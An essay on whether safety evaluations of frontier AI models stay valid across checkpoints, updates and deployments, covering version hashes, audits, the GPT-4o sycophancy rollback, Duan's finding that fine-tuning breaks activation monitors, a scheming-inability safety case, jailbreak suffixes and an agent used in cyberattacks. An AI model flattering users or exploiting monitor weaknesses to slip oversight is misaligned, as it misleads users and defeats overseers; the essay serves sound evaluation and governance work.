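Apollo chose not to issue a reassuring summary of what it had seen, which was probably the most useful thing it could do in the time. The case also shows that early access helps only if the evaluator's existing tests still work. When they don't, the evaluator needs months to build new ones, so a few more days with the model won't make much difference.

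### GPT-5.4 Pro and its missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; SOTA means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author then claimed that, to the best of their knowledge, OpenAI had released Pro without any safety tests. Pro scored 83.3% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Opus 4.6.

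The researchers had discovered the problem by accident with an earlier model. They meant to run a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran them on GPT-5.2 Pro, at a cost of $6,000. The results were unexpectedly good, and when the researchers looked for OpenAI's own figures for comparison, they found no system card for Pro.

A commenter replied that Pro models probably use the same weights as the ordinary ones. The extra software has the model attempt a problem several times and picks the best attempt. OpenAI said in 2025 that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, and referred readers to o3's system card. On the commenter's view, a developer doesn't need to test its own software separately if it has shown that the underlying model is safe even when a malicious user builds software around it.

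The authors accepted much of this. They added a prominent correction saying that Pro was "probably just fancy scaffolding" and that others had noticed the missing cards since at least o3-pro. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters still applied. But they still recommended that independent groups test such systems soon after release.

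I think the corrected version of their complaint is right. Extra attempts can greatly raise a model's success rate, so tests of the ordinary model cover Pro only if the testers also gave it many attempts and a good way of choosing among them. With GPT-5, OpenAI ran its biology tests on the Pro version as well, because the ordinary model was close to the High threshold and more computing power could raise its scores. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI privately did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, though OpenAI could have told them in one sentence of the card for Thinking.

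### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Small tests of two checkpoints are not enough to measure the change between them. Taking over UK AISI's simulated company network requires a 32-step attack. One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

The success rate doubled, but chance could easily explain it. The checkpoints succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts between them. Fisher's exact test asks how often 9 successes would split at least this unevenly if the two checkpoints were equally able. The number of ways for the earlier checkpoint to have three or fewer of the successes, divided by the number of ways to place 9 successes among 20 attempts, is

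(25,200 + 5,400 + 450 + 10) / 167,960 ≈ 0.185

An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so two equally able checkpoints would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. With ten attempts each, the later checkpoint would have needed nine successes for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, the institute would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint.

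For the comparison to be fair, both checkpoints must also have had the same limits on text and tool use for each attempt. Higher limits give a model more chances to recover from mistakes, so they could raise the success rate without any change in the weights.

This result doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally dangerous either. It is consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 60. A developer applying the first checkpoint's result to the second would need to rule out a large rise, and ten attempts are too few to do that. They do show that both checkpoints can complete the whole attack.

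### Names that don't identify a version

After launch, outsiders can't even tell from a model's name which version they are using. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it shortly before the update couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use this episode to argue that a safety claim has two parts: that some system passed a test, and that people who later use a particular name reach that same system. The second part can be false even if the test is excellent. They call a claim "bound" if the name reliably leads to the tested system wherever and whenever someone relies on the claim.

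Ristea and Mavroudis then checked whether OpenAI's service meets this standard. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to its answers, a code meant to show when the configuration behind the service has changed. Over two months, they collected 69,600 observations from six model names, some of which included a date and supposedly referred to a fixed snapshot. None of the six had a fingerprint stable enough to identify one system. New serving software could also change the fingerprint, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI changed any weights, but an outsider can't tell a harmless change from an important one.

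Outsiders can look for changes without the company's help by sending the service the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers, a method called behavioural fingerprinting. But it will usually miss rare changes. If a new version behaves differently on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 300 prompts has only about a 3% chance of including such a prompt. A company that knows the prompts could also train the new version to answer them as the old one did.

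### Hashes and secure hardware

A stronger check uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and making a different file with the same hash is infeasible. A developer could submit the hash of the weights to a regulator before testing begins. If the released weights have the same hash, they are the weights that the evaluators tested.

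*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines cryptographic commitments, which fix a developer's choice of model without revealing the model. In the certification process it describes, the developer sees the test data before committing to a model, and could therefore train the model on the test questions, commit to the result and pass. To prevent this, the developer should have to commit before seeing the test data.

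Outsiders don't have the weights of a model that runs on a company's servers, so they need someone or something they trust to calculate its hash. This could be a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that hashes the weights when it starts up and signs the hash with a secret key. The enclave also signs records of the inputs, so a regulator can check which model produced which answer without seeing the weights.

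The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, has tried a similar arrangement with Google. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that both sides approved the code before AVERI's encrypted questions and the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite entered an enclave on Google's side. Google couldn't read the questions, AVERI couldn't copy the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This shows that the method works for a real commercial model, but Flash-Lite is small and was already public. It isn't yet clear whether the method is practical for a much larger model in the rushed weeks before a launch.

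Checking that the weights match also doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or the tools. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a test environment for regulators that runs AI agents in secure hardware. A monitor compares each action with an approved list before the agent can carry it out, and the hardware produces a tamper-resistant record that several regulators can verify. A developer could similarly extend the filed hash to cover every part of the system, but it would then have to file a new hash whenever it adjusted a filter.

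A hash comparison shows only whether two versions' weights are identical. Compressing the weights to make a model cheaper to run would change the hash even if the answers barely changed, and so would retraining that made the model dangerous. When the hashes differ, the developer has to supply bridging evidence.

### Tests that others can replay

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, wants outsiders to be able to check the tests as well as the model. In *Safety cases we can check together* (August 2026), Tang compares AI models with operating systems, whose makers can publish a hash for each component so anyone can confirm which version they have. She points out that nobody outside a laboratory can confirm that a system card describes the system they are using, or that the published transcripts are complete.

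Her proposal has three steps:

- The developer includes a hash in the name of every version it deploys, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
- Secure hardware records the tests behind the system card, including complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
- The developer places a copy of the model in escrow, to be revealed under conditions set in advance, such as when public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk.

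Anyone could then rerun the tests on the revealed model and compare the answers with the recorded ones. Before revealing the model, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a particular model produced an answer without disclosing the model.

The recording would help show when a developer has chosen a checkpoint that happens to pass, but only if the hardware records the tests of every checkpoint. If the developer can switch it on only for the final run, the public will still see the pass without any earlier failures.

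The escrow step would probably meet the most resistance, because a company's weights may be valuable long after better models appear. It also comes too late to prevent harm from the model itself. It is useful as a deterrent, because a developer that expects people to rerun its tests in two years has a reason to report the results accurately now.

### A minimum wait after filing

A filed hash is more useful if outsiders have time to use it. In November 2026, Wang proposed requiring developers to wait a minimum period between filing and release. Lawfare, a legal and policy publication, has published a related proposal for government testing two or three weeks before general release. The proposal's example is a model with strong hacking skills that comes out days before an election. If officials later blamed the model for interference, nobody would have the evidence to show they were wrong.

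If any change to the weights restarted the waiting period, the developer would have to finish training before the period began. Evaluators would then test the model that the public gets, so nobody would have to argue about how similar two checkpoints are.

It would also discourage late repairs. If evaluators found a moderate fault with two days left, fixing it would mean another three weeks of waiting, so the developer might prefer to argue that the fault doesn't matter. A regulator could allow a shorter wait for a narrow repair if the developer repeats the tests that the repair is most likely to affect. Developers would then try to describe larger changes as narrow repairs, so someone would have to check how large each change was.

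When an unsafe release could do great harm, a short delay can be worthwhile even if it rarely prevents one. Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model. If the model is useful for a year, a three-week delay loses about 0.06B. If an unsafe release would do harm of 99B, the delay is worthwhile if it prevents an unsafe release in at least about one in 1,700 cases.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

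Hashes show which model someone tested, but not whether the company chose sensible tests or described them honestly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

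AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

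An outsider who relies on today's audits therefore still trusts the company not to swap the model. This trust seems reasonable for most purposes, since a deliberate swap would be a serious fraud and several employees would know about it. Honest confusion about versions, as with o1, is more common and much easier for an auditor to catch.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they also get some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. At the highest level, they can fully inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest when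 a decision to deploy depends on the result. By that standard, most of the tests in the table gave outsiders too little access for the results to count for much in a release decision.

Embedded evaluators could check more because they would work inside the company, where they could see which checkpoint each test used, read the training records and watch the company choose which checkpoint to release. When METR reviewed the Opus 4 sabotage report, it uncovered an internal misunderstanding about training only because it happened to ask for details. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to come across such an error.

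California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in autumn 2026 that set standards for independent verification organisations and create a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators.

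### Cost, security and conflicts of interest

Giving outside evaluators more access takes money and staff time from both the company and the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few people who know how to give outsiders secure access, and they are usually busy. Secure enclaves can require everyone involved to be online at once, and cryptographic proofs still need too much computing power for very large models. A shared standard would save some of the time companies and evaluators now spend negotiating terms.

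The security objection is more serious. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities by a rival
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways round its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen passwords or keys
- access that continues after the work is finished

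The risks are real, although Google supported the project and companies like it have an interest in limiting access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan an attack, and a spy might find a small nonprofit easier to break into than Google. Hurel and colleagues respond by matching the protections to the type of access rather than refusing it. For example, temporary accounts and work on the company's premises would prevent several of the seven risks without weakening the tests.

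Developers also influence who tests their models, how much they pay these assessors and what the assessors may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they write before they publish it.

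According to the contract extracts that OpenAI released, the outputs of any snapshot that the public hasn't received are confidential. An evaluator can therefore freely publish tests of the released model, but needs OpenAI's approval to publish a comparison with the checkpoint it tested earlier. That comparison is the evidence outsiders most need to judge whether the early results still apply. OpenAI could help by approving in advance comparisons that reveal no trade secrets.

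Evaluators may also censor themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares their position with that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a good rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic supports.

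With a common fund, developers would no longer pay evaluators directly, but evaluators would still depend on them for access unless someone else decided who gets it. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Embedded evaluators would need these protections most, because they would spend every day with the people whose work they judge.

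## When does an evaluation go out of date?

An evaluation is out of date when it no longer describes the model, its setting or the threats it faces, and its results may then no longer support the release. This can happen even if outsiders can confirm that the weights in use are the ones tested, because a safety claim also depends on the software around the model, who uses it and what they have learned about it.

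### When the weights stay the same

New software can make an old model much more capable. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University gave GPT-4 Turbo an interface designed for finding, editing and running code. The model then solved about 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with about 1.3% when it received the relevant files and had to write the repair in one go. The lower figure was no longer good evidence that the model had weak programming skills. Stored memories, workflows and rules for using tools can also change a model's behaviour, so *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing an update in the configuration the developer will deploy.

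Better elicitation can have a similar effect without new software. In December 2023, Anthropic investigated why Claude 2.1 often failed to find a particular sentence in a very long document. Starting the model's answer with a line that introduced the most relevant sentence raised its score from 27% to 98%.

New jailbreaks can make findings about safeguards out of date. In July 2023, a team that included researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an automatic way to find strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. They developed the strings on small open models, but many also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Earlier tests of refusals may have been accurate for the attacks testers had tried, but they couldn't cover this one.

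Test questions can also leak into the training data of later models. In 2024 the company Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a widely used test. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. A pass on a safety test is much weaker evidence if the model has already seen the test. But if a model has seen the answers to a test of weapons knowledge and still fails, the case that it lacks the knowledge is, if anything, stronger.

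Wider access to a model can quickly invalidate the argument that it is safe. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Any safety argument that relied on Meta vetting users no longer held, although measurements of the models' capabilities were as accurate as before.

Finally, attackers change their methods. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation. A safety case that considered only hackers who ask a chatbot for advice would not have covered this kind of attack.

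Outsiders often can't tell when the software around a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight kept public release notes, but only two used them to flag changes relevant to safety. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation. The same model can also come with different safeguards depending on where a customer buys it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own programming interface does not. A jailbreak test on Azure may therefore be weak evidence of how well the same model resists jailbreaks when bought directly from OpenAI.

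### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before launch but missed the sycophancy that forced it to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that results mostly looked good on automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked how the model handled topics such as suicide and health. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of ordinary users who tried it in an A/B test against the old version seemed to like it.

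None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of candour. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model, which flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

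The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

The A/B test partly measured the same kind of ratings. Since people often like agreeable answers, a sycophantic model was probably more likely to do well than a candid one. For this fault, a good result may even have been evidence that the model was unsafe. The test plan was also out of date. OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

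OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems such as deception, unreliability or personality to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle ones. Letting testers' impressions block a launch addresses the mistake most directly, but it will work only if managers are willing to act on a vague doubt when the quantitative results are good.

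### Monitors that stop working

Updating a model can also make its safeguards outdated. An activation monitor, for example, is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally to flag signs of trouble, such as a harmful request. Developers train the monitor on one version of the model, and training the model further can change the signals the monitor relies on, causing errors on the new version.

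Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. He trained separate monitors to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and a fourth kind to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. He then applied up to twelve updates to each model without changing the monitors. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run, and seven were forms of fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. He tested monitors at six depths in each model, with five training samples for each monitor, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

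Duan measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. He counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and a score below 0.70 after the update as a failure.

| Type of update | Median change in AUC | Comparisons with a big drop | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
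| Quantisation (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same fine-tuning, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning of a quantised model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The monitors for personal information were the most fragile, with big drops in 57% of comparisons. The monitors that separated unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes had big drops in only 8%, even though some of the fine-tuning had targeted refusals. A developer therefore can't rely on which behaviours were trained to predict which monitors will break.

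A small change in AUC can also hide a larger practical loss. Across all updates, the median fall in AUC for harmful requests was only 0.024. But when the monitor was set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the median share of harmful requests it caught fell by 10 percentage points.

Duan also tried to predict the damage without testing the updated model. His software used facts known beforehand, such as the type of update and how well the monitor had worked originally. Its rankings correlated with the actual changes at about 0.67 to 0.72 when he held out a kind of update, monitor or model. It clearly beat simple averages in three of the four tests, but not in the one that held out a model. He describes its role as "triage, not certification", meaning it can help developers decide which monitors to retest first but can't replace the retest.

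Duan could usually repair the damage. He ran the old and new versions on the same unlabelled prompts and used the results to translate the new internal signals into the old format. In a separate set of 216 comparisons, this restored at least half of the lost accuracy in all 111 damaged monitors. The monitors he retrained on the updated models also recovered most of what they had lost.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can break a monitor, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in a commercial product. The 2,520 comparisons are far from independent, because many reuse the same model, update and test questions. Merging the fine-tuning into the weights made almost no difference, so the tests of merged models add little new information. Duan also warns that tests of two small models can't establish what happens in others.

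### Safety cases that respond to monitoring

An outdated safety case is easier to notice if the developer has stated in it what would invalidate the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of successful scheming lacked such a statement. The reviewers' main worry was that better situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so Google DeepMind would be working to improve the abilities whose absence made the model safe. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, so they couldn't know when wider use would exceed the scope of the case.

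Engineers in other industries have developed ways to keep a safety case up to date while a system is in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* introduced one, using an example from aviation. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, showed how to revise the original estimate of risk using measurements from an aircraft that taxis by itself.

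UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The claim is false if the measurement crosses the threshold, but it may still be false otherwise, because an indicator can't detect every way the claim could fail.

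*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapted this approach to AI. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Cârlan and colleagues' proposed management system links the claims in a safety case to live measurements and helps developers revise the case as the model changes. They demonstrated it on a cyber safety case. The process is semi-automated, since software can report that a measurement has crossed a threshold but people still have to judge what this means for the argument.

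Suppose a developer claims that it can detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day. Detection time in regular drills would be a suitable indicator, and a result of three days would trigger a revision. This indicator is a leading one because it can reveal a problem before anyone suffers harm. The number of successful attacks is a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

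Thresholds involve a trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 3,000 conversations each month, and its safety case assumes that no more than 1 in 10,000 contains a serious failure. If a single failure triggers a review, the developer will have a false alarm in about 26% of months even if the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. If it waits for two failures, false alarms fall to about 4% of months. But waiting also lowers the chance of noticing a tenfold rise in the true rate within a month, from 95% to 80%.

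After a breach, an AI developer could switch off a tool, limit access to vetted users or restore an earlier version, much as a car maker might reduce speeds, keep its vehicles out of certain areas or take the whole fleet off the road. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends deciding in advance how and when to monitor a system. Depending on what the monitoring finds, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage of the safety process.

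Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a response may come too late, and that a large safety case has too many claims to monitor them all. They suggest watching for harm that occurs without an earlier warning, which would show that the indicators are inadequate. With AI, a developer also can't monitor copies of published weights on other people's computers, and a model that waits for a safe opportunity to cause harm might not trigger any indicator beforehand.

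Abraham and Bucknall propose three requirements for changes after release. A large enough change in ability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in other behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a system prompt, filter or tool would require disclosure. But a developer can learn whether a new tool has changed the model's abilities only by testing the model with it. A component change should therefore prompt at least a short test to find out whether a full re-evaluation is necessary.

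### Changed medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simpler process for clearing medical devices that are substantially equivalent to existing ones. To qualify, a device must have the same intended use as the existing device, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new clearance.

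A chain of such comparisons can end with a product very different from the one first tested. In 2005, the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy without requiring a clinical trial, partly by comparing it with earlier devices. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. Small changes could also add up across versions of an AI model. If each version is allowed to fail up to 10% more often than the last, the failure rate could reach about 2.6 times the original after ten updates (1.1^10). Comparing every version with a fixed baseline would prevent this.

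The second rule lets a manufacturer agree on future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. For example, a company whose software analyses X-rays might get permission to retrain it on images from new machines, as long as the software still detects a stated share of tumours. The company could then make those changes without a new application.

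A developer could set limits in advance for changes to a filter or system prompt, but this would be harder for reinforcement learning, which can produce new abilities that nobody specified. The idea of an intended use also fits a general-purpose model badly, as it does in the comparison with drugs.

American aviation rules start from the opposite presumption. A company that changes an approved aircraft must generally show that the changed aircraft meets the safety rules in force when it applies for the change, even if the original design met older ones. Exceptions include changes that aren't significant and parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect. A change counts as significant if, for instance, the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. If the change is extensive enough, the aircraft needs a completely new approval.

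An early assessment of a piece of flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX became inadequate when Boeing changed the software. Late in development, Boeing gave it much more power to push the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the aircraft in 2017 as a new version of one from the 1960s, and key officials later told investigators that they hadn't known about the change. Two crashes, in which the software played a central part, killed 346 people. A test of an early model checkpoint may likewise become inadequate after more training.

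The exception for unaffected parts doesn't carry over well to AI. Engineers can often show that a new seat won't weaken a wing, but the effects of retraining are much harder to contain. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* also contrasts aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification, with AI systems that keep changing. Unlike aircraft, AI systems can face millions of users looking for ways to make them misbehave.

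### Three changes and what to retest

Suppose a developer tested the final weights of a chat model without web access and released the model in September. The developer is now considering three changes: a system prompt that makes the model sound warmer, another round of reinforcement learning, and a tool for browsing the web. The table shows which test findings would still hold after each change.

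| September's finding | New system prompt | Reinforcement learning | Browsing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can help with known weapons | Survives | Survives as a precaution | Survives |
| The model can't replace a top weapons specialist | Survives if testers could write their own prompts | Renew | Renew with the tool |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Renew | Renew | Renew for tasks that use the web |
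| The model respects its limits when working alone | Renew with a short test | Renew in full | Renew with the tool |
| Filters and activation monitors work | Spot-check | Renew | Renew on web content |

A change to the system prompt requires the least retesting. Testers of the September model could already use whatever prompts they liked, so new instructions about tone are unlikely to reveal a weapons skill that the testers missed. But the new prompt may change how the model treats a distressed or angry user. Abbas and colleagues recommend running each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one, then measuring how often the outcome changes, for example from refusing to answering. They point out that this measure misses changes in what an answer says. It would have detected little of GPT-4o's flattery, because the model was still answering the requests. The developer therefore also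 needs to score the content of the replies, including for sycophancy.

Reinforcement learning requires the most retesting because the weights change. If September's tests found a dangerous ability, the developer should keep the matching safeguards unless new evidence shows that the ability has gone. It should recheck every finding that the model can't or won't do something. To save time, it could run the automated weapons tests first and repeat the expert exercises only if the scores have used up the safety buffer. It should repeat all the alignment tests and include some questions that weren't used to choose the new checkpoint. Given Duan's results, it should also routinely retest the activation monitors.

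The browsing tool does not change the model's weights, so customers who keep it switched off can still rely on the September results. For customers who use the tool, the developer needs to find out whether the model can assemble dangerous information from several websites, and whether instructions hidden in a web page can take control of the model. Old test questions may no longer measure what the model can do unaided, because it could look up published answers. The developer should use private questions or block the pages that contain the answers.

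If the developer plans to release all three changes together, it also has to test the combination. GPT-4o's changes, for example, had each looked good alone but caused problems together.

Retesting is easier if the developer recorded how it ran the original tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Without those settings, the developer can't tell whether a different score comes from the update or from a change in how the test was run.

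### Can developers retest every release?

Developers can object that they update models too often to repeat every test. This is a good argument against running the full set of tests after each small edit to a system prompt, but it is less convincing for new weights. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind one DeepSeek model name in nineteen months. A three-week test would fit between releases at that pace, though companies may also make unannounced changes.

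Delaying an update also loses less benefit than delaying a new model, because people can keep using the current version. If the model's benefit over a year is B and an update makes it 5% more useful, waiting three weeks to retest the update loses only about 0.003B. If an unsafe update would do harm of 99B and retesting would catch 90% of unsafe updates, the wait is worthwhile when the chance that the update is unsafe exceeds about 1 in 30,000.

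The shortage of skilled testers is a stronger objection. If a developer released new weights every week and each version needed three weeks of expert testing, the developer would need three teams working at once. It could instead combine the changes into fewer releases, which would also reduce the number of combinations to test. Or it could retest only the steps of the safety argument that an update affects, using the five fields that Reynolds proposes for comparing studies (object, population, conditions, outcome and period) to identify them. This would save less testing after retraining, when most of the steps are in doubt.

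When a repair is too urgent to wait three weeks, the developer can often restore the previous version while it tests the repair, as long as that version's test results are still valid. If a new jailbreak works on both versions, going back won't help, and the developer may have to restrict access until it has tested a fix.

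## What do laws and company frameworks require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. EU law comes closest to requiring proof of safety, because developers must decide that the risks are acceptable and justify that decision to the European Commission. The state laws mostly require developers to publish what they have done.

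### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the law, developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Article 55 doesn't set a standard of proof, specify which version to test or mention outside evaluators.

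A developer can fill these gaps by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission considers an adequate way to show compliance. The signatories listed in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show compliance another way.

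The rules on testing are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues). In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described this chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), the duties underlying the code have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

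The Code requires a developer to complete a full assessment before putting a model on the market. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a date, an amount of training or an expansion of access.

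The Code puts the burden of proof on the developer, which may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, but the developer also writes the criteria. It must define measurable tiers of risk for each of the four dangers, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain why staying within its limits is safe enough. It can express its estimates in words such as "moderate". Two developers that are each 95% sure their model is safe could therefore make opposite decisions and both comply with the Code.

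The Code doesn't clearly require tests of the exact weights that the developer will release. It defines "model" to include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that many people use. A developer doesn't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate". The developer must also leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, improvements in capability after the assessment. These rules seem to let a developer rely on tests of an earlier checkpoint if it can explain why they still apply and leaves a large enough margin. The Code doesn't specify how similar the tested and released versions must be.

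### Model reports and updates

The developer has to send the results to the Commission's AI Office in a model report, which must include:

- why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins the developer used, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate the justification
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- which versions it is releasing, and how their risks and safeguards differ
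- all relevant test results, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across versions
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part

A report like this would have prevented much of the confusion about o1's two checkpoints, at least inside the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

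The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office therefore might not receive the full test results until three weeks after the model's release.

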